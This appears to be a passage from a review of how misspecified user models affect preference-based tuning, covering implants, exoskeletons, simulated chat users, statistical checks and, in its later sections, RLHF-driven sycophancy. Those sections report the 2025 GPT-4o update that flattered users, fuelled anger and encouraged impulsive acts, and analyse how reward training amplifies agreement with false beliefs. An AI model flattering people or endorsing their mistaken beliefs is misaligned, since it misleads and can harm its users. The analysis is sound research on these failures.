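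The students' preference is less impressive because the rival encoders were weak, though that weakness can't explain the low agreement. Even a badly tuned deep encoder would probably have beaten the naive one. The win over average parameters is more convincing, but a control encoder tuned on random answers, or on another student's answers, would have shown how much of the gain came from the student's own choices. A reading test would also have helped. In the final duels, the students answered much the same question as during tuning, so the results show that they got what they liked, which may not be easier to read.

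Schoinas and colleagues take the result as evidence that the method is robust to real human responses. That seems right for this task, and somewhat reassuring about preference-based optimisation in general. The system did not need a model of why the students preferred an image, as long as its 13 parameters could produce images they liked. The result is much less reassuring about testing on simulated users, because a designer who trusted the simulated error of 0.07 would have been wrong by a factor of almost four.

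### What blind patients would add

Testing with a blind patient would also replace the simulated eye with a real one. The researchers had introduced all the errors in the simulated eyes that the students used. A real retina may differ from the forward model in ways that no setting of the 13 parameters can correct.

The duels would also be harder for patients. The students could look back and forth between the two images, but an implant can show only one at a time, so a patient would have to remember the first while judging the second. Real phosphenes also fade during viewing, unlike the images on the monitor. Patients would experience brightness directly, sometimes painfully, instead of reading it as a number beside the picture.

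Tests with sighted volunteers also cannot show whether the optimised currents are safe. Schoinas and colleagues warn that deep networks can produce unpredictable outputs. Most implants have built-in stimulation limits, but the researchers want further checks that the currents cause no harm. Patients also want an implant to help them find a door or recognise a cup, and a preference between two still pictures of a digit is at best a proxy for how well it does that.

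### Twenty duels with an exoskeleton

Exoskeleton trials let the user feel the real device. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned a motorised hip exoskeleton for five healthy adults. Six parameters determined how strongly the motors pushed or pulled at each point of the stride. Participants tried two settings at a time while walking on a treadmill and reported which they preferred. After 20 of these choices, they compared the system's best setting with random ones, without being told that the tuning was over.

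They chose the tuned setting in 136 of 150 choices (90.7%). Sessions averaged about 21 minutes, which is encouragingly short compared with the 33 hours that Park and Collins's simulated comparisons would have taken, although Park and Collins's system also had to learn how people value each outcome.

Participants picked the tuned setting less often when the random one resembled it. This is expected if the link function is roughly right, and it supports the assumption, used in the ceiling estimate for the implant, that agreement drops when the options are close.

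As with the implant, the comparison was weak. The random settings stayed within sensible limits, but the trial did not include a good standard setting, such as one tuned for an average walker. It therefore shows that tuning with 20 duels beats random settings, but not whether personal tuning is worth the effort.

The physiological results have the same limitation. At the three treadmill speeds, participants used 14.5–15.4% less energy with the tuned assistance than with the exoskeleton switched off. But the switched-off exoskeleton adds 3.8 kg of dead weight, and participants used only 8.6–13.0% less energy than when they walked without it. These tests included only two or three people. In a separate comparison with two people, peak muscle activity was 19% higher at one speed and 23% higher at another with random settings than with the tuned setting. This at least suggests that the participants'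 preferences were physically sensible.

Liu and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand in which the program searched for the peak of a simple function of four variables, using answers that followed the function's values. It did not simulate walkers. The search went faster when most new candidates came from near the settings that the model already rated highly. This advantage seemed to hold with people. When the researchers left this feature out, peak muscle activity was 6% higher at one speed and 21% higher at the other, again in two people.

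They also report that the search settled within 20 duels when the feature was on and kept fluctuating when it was off. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if 90% of the candidates come from around the current favourites, the search will tend to settle whether or not those favourites are good. As the theory of self-chosen questions predicts, a search using a wrong user model could settle in the same way.

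Other robot-tuning trials, such as Menn and colleagues' work with crash reports, are less relevant to misspecification. A person can judge a quadcopter by watching it, whereas an exoskeleton changes how the person judging it walks.

### An optimiser trained on synthetic typists

Liao and colleagues trained an optimiser on synthetic typists, hoping it would then need fewer attempts with a real person. The optimiser sets the width and height of the keys on a mid-air virtual-reality keyboard, where smaller keys are quicker to reach but easier to miss. Both dimensions can range from 20 to 40 millimetres.

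The optimiser in this experiment scored each sentence by typing speed (70%) and accuracy (30%) instead of using duels. The results therefore concern a wrong model of how people perform, not of what they like.

The researchers first had five people type on the keyboard to fit the parameters of the movement and error models. They then generated synthetic typists from the fitted ranges. In an earlier simulation of touchscreen typing, the trained optimiser had come close to the best keyboard by about the second attempt, provided the new synthetic typists resembled those in training.

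Twelve people then typed ten sentences with each of three optimisers, Liao and colleagues' own and two rivals. The first rival carried over data from the five earlier typists, and the second learned from the twelve participants one after another. The three optimisers did not differ significantly over the whole session. When each sentence was tested separately, Liao and colleagues' optimiser was ahead of the first rival at sentences two and three, and ahead of the second at sentence three. From about the sixth sentence, all three performed alike.

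The result for sentence three is fairly convincing (p = 0.002). The result for sentence two is not (p = 0.040), since ten independent tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one value that low by luck. The head start seen in simulation therefore carried over to people, but only for one or two sentences. According to the paper's introduction, the method also outperforms standard Bayesian optimisation and manual adjustment, but the experiment with people included neither.

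The timing of this lead is informative. The network trained on synthetic typists had sole control for the first three sentences. From the fourth, a novelty detector could transfer some of the control to an ordinary acquisition rule that relied on the participant's own data. The detector compares each result with the range it expects from synthetic typists and calculates a p-value, which is low if the result is surprising. If the average p-value p̄ falls below 0.1, the ordinary rule gets a weight of

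(0.1 − p̄) / 0.1

Liao and colleagues describe a few participants as well modelled. For these people the ordinary rule got a weight of around 0.3 to 0.5, compared with 0.7 to 1.0 for the participants they call novel. By the formula, the well-modelled participants had average p-values of 0.05 to 0.07. A typist who really came from the synthetic population would average about 0.5, and the ordinary rule would get no weight. Either even the best-modelled participants were quite unlike the synthetic typists, or the detector was overconfident about what synthetic typists do.

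The weights also tended to rise during the session, possibly because of practice. Real people get used to an unfamiliar keyboard, whereas each synthetic typist has the same speed and precision throughout.

In this case, misspecification did little lasting damage, because the system measured the outcome directly and could fall back on those measurements. Participants also rated the workload similarly for all three optimisers.

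### Two artists and a loop that rarely finished

The least successful of these trials is also the closest to ordinary work. 3D artists often have to simplify a model by removing polygons, the small flat faces that make up its surface, without spoiling its appearance. In 2022, Ou, Buschek and colleagues worked with an industrial partner to build a tool for this, described in *The Human in the Infinite Loop*. A server produced four simplified versions of a model, the artist rated them, and preferential Bayesian optimisation used the ratings to set nine control parameters for the next four versions.

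Two professional artists used the tool for three months and started 549 runs. They stopped 415 of these after the first set of versions, before any optimisation. Of the 134 runs that used the optimiser, only 16 (12%) ended with a result that satisfied the artist.

The researchers then tested 20 people in the laboratory, 16 of whom had no experience of 3D modelling. Each simplified five objects, such as a teapot and a cow, once with the wireframe visible and once without. Participants were satisfied in 97 of the 200 runs (48.5%). The novices were easier to please than the professionals, and the objects were simpler.

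Ratings should rise as a search gets closer to what the person wants. In the laboratory, 79 runs lasted at least four rounds, long enough to test for a trend, and the average rating rose significantly in only four of them. This slightly understates how well the tool worked, because it excludes participants who were happy after two or three rounds and stopped, but the result is still poor for those who continued.

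Interviews with the artists revealed several ways in which their answers broke the optimiser's assumptions:

- One artist gave two identical models of a head ratings of 4 and 1 in the same round. He explained that his ratings depended on what he had seen before, and that he tended to give one model in each round a terrible rating.
- He also sometimes changed his objective partway through, for example by deciding to accept more polygons for the sake of better visual quality.
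- The other artist gave a wheel the top rating of 5 although its geometry was faulty. The fault was at the back, and the tool showed the wheel from the front.
- After many rounds, it became frustrating to see flawed versions when a partly good one had already appeared.

The habit of always rating one model badly is especially damaging because it keeps producing false information. The tool converted each set of four ratings into six pairwise preferences, so a 4 and a 1 for identical heads became a clear preference for one of them. If the two heads came from different parameter settings, the optimiser learned to avoid a setting that was just as good as the other.

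Earlier outputs also influenced later answers. Ou and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, in which people judge new outputs against those they have already seen, and loss aversion, in which people hold on to a good version and judge later ones harshly. The usual choice formulas assume independent random errors and include neither effect.

It is harder to tell how much of the failure was the users' fault. Ou and colleagues think human error probably started it, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. An average laboratory run had five rounds, so the optimiser had ratings for only about 20 versions to guide a search over nine parameters. Even a perfectly consistent user might have finished unsatisfied. A simulated user with steady preferences would have been a good control. The researchers suggest such a study for the future, but they had no simulated gain of their own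 to compare with. They had expected quick convergence, based on earlier work on preferential Bayesian optimisation, but did not see it.

The use of ratings instead of duels also matters, because in a duel between the two identical heads, the artist might have noticed that neither was better.

### Does the way of answering matter?

The group later tested this directly in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces*. The work dates from 2022, but Ou and colleagues published it only in October 2026. They compared six ways of answering in an online experiment with 360 people. Half tuned the colours of photographs, and half tuned automatic summaries of news articles. Participants rated one option at a time, chose between two, rated several side by side, or ranked several. The ranking either excluded ties, allowed them, or used a hybrid format in which people could also show how far apart the options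 were. Every interface let people answer "I don't know".

Rating one option at a time did worst, taking more rounds than choosing between two in both tasks. Human judgement doesn't fully explain this, because each rating round showed one option instead of two, and the rating interfaces used a different optimiser from the others. Choosing between two took the least time per round. Longer lists took more time per round, but no more per option.

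Ou and colleagues recommend the hybrid ranking, saying it led to higher utility than every other interface in both tasks. Their statistics support this only for the photographs. For the summaries, the hybrid was not significantly better than the other two rankings, and the utility learned from simple pairs was higher than the hybrid's. Comparing these utilities is dubious anyway, because the optimiser infers them from the answers. Their scale depends on how consistent the answers are and on what the model assumes about noise, so a higher utility from one interface needn't mean a better photograph.

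The users' own reports are easier to interpret. They were about equally satisfied with the hybrid and with simple pairs. In the photograph task, they rated the hybrid about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale for letting them give clear feedback. Simple pairs remain a good choice for a designer who wants quick answers.

Direct ratings rose over the rounds in both tasks, unlike in the polygon study. The summaries got shorter while their overlap with a human-written summary stayed about the same, which was roughly the goal of the task. The searches were also easier, with four parameters for the summaries and five for the colours, and the participants were unusually careful. The researchers kept data from 360 of 635 people, excluding, among others, those who answered too fast to have read the text or looked at the picture. A deployed system would also have to learn from these hurried users.

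All the optimisers had beaten random search on four artificial test functions. The experiment with people didn't include random search, so it can't show whether the optimisers would beat it with people too. Some of the improvement over the rounds might have come from people getting used to the task.

The tied and undecided answers are perhaps the most useful part of the experiment. People declared ties more often when they ranked a list with ties allowed than when they chose between two options, and they answered "I don't know" more often when a ranking did not permit ties. Forcing a choice therefore hides some of the indifference that a choice model should account for. But the optimisers for pairs and rankings could not use either kind of answer, so the researchers discarded both. Liu and colleagues' exoskeleton handled ties better. When a walker felt no difference between two settings,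 the system recorded one vote for each, which kept their estimated utilities level and increased the model's confidence that they were close. Neither system could learn from "I don't know" answers.

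## Chat assistants: simulated users compared with real people

To simulate a chat assistant's user, developers give a language model a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and have it write the user's side of the conversation. One reason they do this is that training takes far more user replies than any panel of volunteers could write. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, put the number needed for one training run at about four million.

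A simulated user that writes messages can be wrong in more ways than one that only chooses between two options. Its messages determine how much information the assistant gets and how much difficult behaviour it has to handle, and therefore which situations it learns from. Often a language model also scores the conversation, in place of a real person's opinion.

### Simulated and real customers

In τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents, a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer instead and compared them with 31 language models, keeping the tasks and the agent (GPT-5.2) fixed. The 165 tasks concern airline bookings and online shopping. The agent can look up and change records but must follow company policy, and it passes a task if the database ends up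 in the right state. Three separate batches of people each covered all the tasks, which shows how much groups of people differ.

Their User-Sim Index is the plain average of six scores out of 100:

- **Communication style**, such as politeness and the length of messages.
- **Information pattern**, meaning how much the customer reveals at a time.
- **Clarification**, including how often the customer sounds certain or unsure.
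- **Error reaction**, such as complaints, accusations and changes of approach.
- **Outcome**, or how closely the agent's success rate matches its success rate with people.
- **Evaluation**, or how closely the model's ratings of a conversation match people's ratings.

The first four scores compare how often simulated and real customers do something. If the rates are M and H, the score is

100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

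GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, while people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

For the outcome score, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five groups by difficulty and average the gap in success rates across the groups. Without the sorting, errors could cancel. If an agent did ten points better with simulated customers than with people on easy tasks and ten points worse on hard ones, the overall rates could still agree.

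The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while the batches of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Communication style accounts for about two fifths of the difference (45.1 for the model, 87.4 for people) and evaluation for almost a quarter (74.3 and 97.4). DeepSeek-V3.1 came fairly close to people in its reactions to errors (87.6 and 93.5).

Developers should therefore look at the component scores before the total. The total weights the components equally by convention, but a simulated user that is too polite may distort a test less than one that gives every order number at once. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for style, yet the agent's success rates with GPT-4o as the user differed from its rates with people by 9.6 percentage points on average, slightly more than the 8.1 points between batches of people.

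Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within the GPT series. Telling the model how people behave didn't help either. In a small trial of 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some behaviours moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Too much cooperation and praise

Real customers tended to begin with something like "I need help with a return", while many simulated customers gave a name, an email address and an order number in the first message. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to accuse it, while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, was more likely to change its approach. It did so in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people.

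This makes the agent's job easier. It completed 63.6% of the tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. With the four models specially trained to imitate people, its success rate was below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the task instructions, not to greater realism.

The simulated ratings of the experience of the conversation were too high. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that people had also rated. Its ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were also much higher, but its ratings of task success were slightly lower.

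Customers' judgements also differed from the results of the automatic check. Of the conversations that failed the check, customers considered 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check may be too strict, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but the customers may also be mistaken, because they can't see the database. A customer who is told that a refund is on its way will probably be satisfied whether or not the agent has issued it.

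The human participants were also playing a role, with no flight to catch and no money at stake, so an angry customer with a cancelled booking might differ from the simulators even more than these participants did. Most were also English-speaking Americans. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) studied demographic differences on the shopping tasks and concluded that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people and can hide such differences. For example, if an agent solved 80% of tasks for people who write standard English and 50% for people who write another dialect, tests with a simulator that writes only standard English would not reveal the lower rate.

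### A narrower range of users

The behavioural scores in the User-Sim Index compare overall rates. If real customers are polite in 15% of their messages, a simulator that is polite in 15% of the messages in every conversation gets a perfect score for politeness, even if the customers divide into a very polite minority and a brusque majority. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of behaviour instead.

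Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. A language model extracted the user's goal from each, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals in new conversations. Another language model described how each user made requests, gave background, responded to answers and so on. A clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 500 types of behaviour, and they compared how often each type occurred among real and simulated users.

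The main measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint and is zero when they are identical. Between real users with similar goals, it was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The lowest figures for simulators were 0.246 in coding, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.411 in writing, from UserLM-8b. UserLM-8b is a small model trained on the user's side of WildChat, which gave it an unfair advantage. The next lowest figure in writing was 0.466. For every simulator, a simple classifier could tell real from simulated users by their descriptions at least 90% of the time.

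The differences in coding resemble those in customer service. Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated users rarely wrote in the terse, commanding style of some real users, and their messages had too many greetings, thanks and goodbyes. Like real users, they tended to reject a proposed solution and ask for another.

Some of the measured gap may come from differences between the assistants rather than from the simulators. The real users talked to older versions of ChatGPT, while the simulated users talked to a 2026 Qwen model. People who get better answers have less to complain about and would probably behave differently. The comparison between real users doesn't account for this, because both groups used the older assistants.

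Mixing two simulators helped when they behaved differently from each other. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each conversation lowered the coding divergence to 0.226. Pairing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves similarly, gave a worse result than Gemma alone.

HumanLM-opinion, a small model trained to imitate people, had very different results in the two studies. It scored about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro in Mehri and colleagues' coding test but only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index. A simulator must follow detailed instructions in a customer-service task but has more freedom in a coding conversation. Fidelity therefore seems to depend on the task, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence of fidelity in another.

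### Assistants that differ only in their simulated user

A simulator could be unrealistic in ways that don't matter for training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this by training several copies of one small assistant, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, and changing only the simulated user. They built all the simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

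- The plain role-player follows an instruction to act as a human user with a certain goal.
- The second role-player starts from a real person's first message and improvises the rest.
- The third has a random persona in its instructions, such as an impatient user.
- The fine-tuned simulator learned to predict what real users wrote next in WildChat.

Each conversation lasted up to five exchanges. The simulated user was given the goal, but the assistant had to infer it. Two other language models, which were also given the goal, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise that score.

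In the final test, 283 people wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with the assistants' help. At each turn they saw replies from two assistants side by side and picked one, and the conversation continued from that reply. This gave at least 450 comparisons for each pair of assistants.

The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6% of its duels against the original, untrained copy. The one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the role-player's assistant. These three figures fit the Bradley-Terry model almost exactly. Multiplying the odds that the role-player's assistant beats the original (1.02) by the odds that the simulator's assistant beats the role-player's (1.34) gives 1.37, which predicts a 57.9% win rate for the simulator's assistant against the original, close to the observed 58.1%.

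The 50.6% has a 95% confidence interval from 46.5% to 54.9%, so the role-player may have helped a little. On WildBench, a set of real requests on which language models judge the replies, the role-player's assistant beat the original 55.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned simulator's assistant did so 68.4% of the time. But WildBench comes from the same source as the fine-tuned simulator's training data, so the test with people is fairer.

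Even that test may slightly overstate the fine-tuned simulator's advantage. The people did only writing tasks, and on WildBench the simulator's advantage over the plain role-player was greatest in creative writing, role play and editing, with no significant difference in mathematics or coding. They also didn't try the assistants trained with the better role-players. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the persona role-player lost to the fine-tuned simulator's assistant in 58.5% of comparisons, while the plain role-player's assistant lost in 63.9%.

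### Testing an assistant with someone else's simulator

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with every simulator. The table shows the average score from the two judging models, converted to a scale of 0 to 100. The last row gives the scores with a simulator that Suh and colleagues fine-tuned on later conversations and used only for testing.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with plain role-player | With role-player, real first message | With role-player, personas | With fine-tuned simulator |
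|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player, real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player, personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the plain role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player, but only 12 when tested with the fine-tuned simulator. A developer who used only the plain role-player would have seen no sign of a problem. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gained almost 22 points when tested with that simulator, and it had the highest score in every row, including those for role-players it was not trained with.

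The difference grew as conversations got longer. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, scores fell in longer conversations both for assistants trained with that simulator and for those trained with the role-player that starts from a real message, but they fell faster for those trained with the role-player. A cooperative simulated user gives an assistant little practice in recovering from a misunderstanding.

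Suh and colleagues suggest testing with other simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people. The table puts the assistants in a plausible order but greatly overstates how much they improved. The plain role-player's assistant gained about 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators but almost nothing with people. One likely reason is that the same two language models gave all the scores. Changing the simulated user doesn't correct any errors these judges make, and Zhou and colleagues found that such judges can be too generous.

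### Bigger simulators

Suh and colleagues tested whether a stronger language model plays a better user by replacing the persona role-player's underlying model with newer ones of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The resulting assistants beat the untrained one in 60.0% and 63.3% of WildBench comparisons, respectively, against 61.3% with the older model. Suh and colleagues conclude that scaling brings no significant gain, which is a little too strong, because the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter model beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter model in 53.3% of comparisons, just outside the margin of error.

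Size helped the fine-tuned simulator more. Assistants trained with its 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions beat the untrained assistant in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of comparisons, respectively. Almost all of the gain came between 14 and 32 billion parameters, so it's hard to say whether the trend would continue. Suh and colleagues didn't test the larger versions with people.

Their explanation is that a stronger model playing a user writes more fluently but no more like a human, whereas a larger model fine-tuned on real messages captures more of what people do. The larger fine-tuned simulators did predict people's messages better than the smaller ones.

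### A simulator trained to be difficult

Researchers at Meta have tried to build difficult behaviour into simulated users. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations, then on users' own reports of why they wrote each message. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits at suitable moments. These habits include withholding criteria, gradually changing requirements and refusing to clarify requests.

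They then trained one agent with MIMESIS as the simulated user and another with GPT-5.5, and tested both with nine other simulators on eight kinds of task. The MIMESIS agent scored 1.5 to 4.6 points higher with all nine, and averaged 29.5 compared with 26.1 for the GPT-5.5 agent. Adding feedback based on the simulator's private reasoning raised the average to 31.1.

The nine wins out of nine are weaker evidence than they seem, because Mehri and colleagues found that many simulators behave much alike, so the nine results are not independent. Phan and colleagues report no test of the trained agents with people. The assistant trained with the plain role-player had also improved with unfamiliar simulators, but it then failed to impress people. MIMESIS may well be a better training partner than GPT-5.5, but the evidence so far comes from simulated users.

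Phan and colleagues also give a larger estimate of how much ordinary simulators inflate success on τ-bench. They report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeds in 63.6% of conversations with people and in 82.4–84.4% when three leading models play the customer. However, Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that figure, part of the roughly 20-point difference is due to GPT-5.5 being a better agent than GPT-5.2.

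### Five helpful users

Real people can also be easier for a model to deal with than simulated ones. Qian and colleagues trained two Qwen models with a simulated user, then had them play two guessing games. In one, the model asks yes-or-no questions to work out what the user is thinking of. In the other, it must uncover the hidden twist in a strange story. GPT-4o played the user first, and then five computer science doctoral students did.

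Both models did better with the students. In the first game, which had 41 test rounds, the smaller model won 32 (78%) instead of 25 (61%), and the larger one won 32 (78%) instead of 23 (56%). In the story game, the smaller model's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

The reason can be found in the conversation logs. GPT-4o usually answered with "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", as instructed. The students were supposed to judge the questions without revealing the answer, but they treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. One student said that an event happened in the past, "but not that far".

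Qian and colleagues take this as encouraging evidence that their models work well with cooperative people, but it is at least as much evidence that the simulated user had the wrong set of possible answers. If the players had answered only yes or no, the improvement might have disappeared. The researchers call the test preliminary, and five computer scientists playing a game are unlikely to represent users in general.

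As with the scripted teachers for robots, the difference between simulated and real users can be in either direction. In Zhou and colleagues' customer service study, real customers usually made the agent's task harder than simulated customers did, and they held back information that the simulators revealed. In Qian and colleagues' guessing games, students made the task easier and gave away information that the simulator did not reveal.

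Testing with the same simulated user as in training may also give false confidence. Qian and colleagues generally got better results from training with GPT-4o as the user than with the cheaper Qwen3-32B, but GPT-4o also played the user in the test. They acknowledge that this match probably helped. Models trained with Qwen3-32B still did well when tested with GPT-4o, so they had learned more than how to respond to one simulator.

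### When real users approve of the wrong thing

Replacing simulated users with real ones doesn't solve the problem if the system learns from their approval and approval is a poor guide to what helps them. For example, on 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

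In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), OpenAI attributes the increase in sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believed sometimes favour agreeable replies. It also believed that the adjustments together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

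Pre-release tests had looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test specifically for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results.

The mistake was to assume that a reply that earns a thumbs-up is good for the user. Someone who asks for an opinion on a bad business plan can say immediately how the answer felt, but may need a year to find out whether it was right. The ratings and the trial both came from real people, so a more realistic simulated user would have approved of the update too.

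### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains how a modest preference for agreement can become a strong habit. It considers prompts in which the user signals a false belief and divides the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let t be the strength of training, meaning how far it pushes the model towards high rewards r. In the ideal case, training multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting replies by

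(average of e^(t·r) among agreeing replies) / (average of e^(t·r) among correcting replies)

Suppose a model agrees with a false belief in 20% of its replies before training, and every agreeing reply has a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one. With t = 1, training raises the share of agreeing replies to 29%. With t = 4, it raises the share to 65%. If the model had never agreed before training, the share would stay at zero in both cases.

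If the choice model is correct, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that people choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing replies beat a correcting reply 60% of the time, and the rest win only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower because the logistic formula turns a 1% win rate into a very large penalty.

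To measure how common the problem is, the researchers used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with public reward models trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

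The 30–40% figure is somewhat uncertain. The researchers produced the two kinds of reply with different instructions, one to support the user and the other to be factually accurate, so the reward models may have responded partly to a warmer or more confident tone. But the direction of the later change suggests that the measured gap was at least partly real.

### A wrong choice model can push either way

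In the analysis, sycophancy can arise even when the choice model is correct. If people reward too much agreement, the trained model will agree too much, even if their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly and the system learns their preferences perfectly.

A wrong choice model adds a separate error. In the earlier four-reply counterexample, replies A and B agree with the user, and C and D correct them. People choose A over C 41% of the time, A over D 13%, B over C 36% and B over D 98%. The correcting reply wins three of the four pairings, but B beats D so often that the average log-odds are 0.32 in favour of agreement. In the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, however, the agreeing replies score 0.07 lower on average than the correcting ones.

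In this example, the wrong model happens to make training less sycophantic than would be expected from people's log-odds. Swapping the labels makes the error harmful, because people's log-odds then favour correction while the learned reward favours agreement. Misspecification can therefore hide a bias towards agreement in people's log-odds or create one in the learned reward.

The same paper limits how large this error can be. If all the relevant probabilities, real and predicted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the predictions are wrong by ε on average, the reward gap can fall short of the average log-odds by at most

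ε / (δ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of five percentage points, the limit is 0.56, equivalent to a preference of about 64% in a single duel. An average preference for agreement above this limit would certainly carry over into the reward, but a weaker one might not.

The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that sycophancy will be worse if the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, because people who hold a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are collected this way, so if the conjecture is right, they are especially biased despite being the most authentic source of feedback.

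Suh and colleagues' experiment shows that the choice of simulated user changes whether people like the resulting assistant. Some participants said they preferred longer, better organised or more personal replies. No admissions officer assessed whether the personal statements had improved, and a more flattering assistant might have won the same head-to-head comparisons.

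## How to detect that the user model is wrong

A designer can't observe a person's utility directly, so they have to judge a user model by how well it predicts the person's answers. The checks below are roughly in the order a designer could use them. Some fit into an ordinary tuning session, while others need so many duels that they are only practical in a pilot study.

### Asking the same question twice

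Repeated duels measure response noise. If someone picks A over B with probability p and answers independently each time, two answers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If a person independently chooses A over B with probability p = 0.8 each time they are asked, they will give the same answer twice 68% of the time. A perfect model would always predict A and be right 80% of the time, so it can agree with the person more often than they agree with themselves.

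Real sessions mix easy and hard pairs, so the average agreement between repeated choices, a, gives only a range for the highest accuracy that any model can reach, from a to (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. If agreement is 68%, the range is 68% to 80%, and a model that predicts 75% of choices correctly may be close to the best possible. Estimating agreement takes a fair amount of data, since the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with 20 repeats and about 9 with 100.

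Designers should swap the two options when they repeat a duel. Otherwise, a person who always picks the first one will look perfectly consistent. In *Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (Houben, Reinten and colleagues, 2023), 30 listeners compared ten strengths of a hearing aid's noise reduction, judging every pair twice in each order. That took 180 duels and about an hour and a half per person. In an ordinary session, 20 swapped repeats would be enough to expose a strong habit of choosing by position.

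The time between repeats matters too. For the person whose ranking of the heating schedules changed from day to day, repeated answers would agree 100% of the time within a day but only 61.5% of the time on different days. This difference suggests that the model omits something that varies between days.

Repeats cannot reveal a consistent bias, such as overweighting the end of every clip, because it affects both answers in the same way.

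### Adding log-odds along a chain of three

In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along a chain of options, which a designer can test with only three options. For the heating schedules, the choice rates are 60% for A over B, 90% for B over C and 55% for A over C. These rates fail the test, since the first two imply 93% for the third. The probit formula implies 94%, so a violation this large counts against both link functions.

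The test statistic is the gap

G = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) − log-odds(A over C)

For these choice rates, G is 0.41 + 2.20 − 0.20 = 2.40. With n duels per pair, its standard error is roughly the square root of the sum of 1/(n·p(1 − p)) over the three pairs. That gives 0.62 for 50 duels per pair and 0.98 for 20. If the designer rejects the model whenever the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the chance of detecting the violation is approximately:

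| How often A really beats C | G | 20 duels per pair | 50 duels per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.40 | 69% | 97% |
| 80% | 1.20 | 21% | 45% |

The violation in the second row is half as large. A session of 60 duels, 20 for each pair, would fail to detect it about four times out of five. An 80% chance of detecting it would take roughly 117 duels per pair, or 350 in all.

These figures assume independent answers. If the person's ranking changes from day to day, 20 duels collected on two days give little more information than two answers. The designer should also mix the duels from the three pairs, because a change of mind halfway through could otherwise look like a violation. With only 20 duels, B has a 12% chance of beating C every time, which makes the estimated log-odds infinite. Adding half a win to each side avoids this and barely changes the power.

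### Testing many options at once

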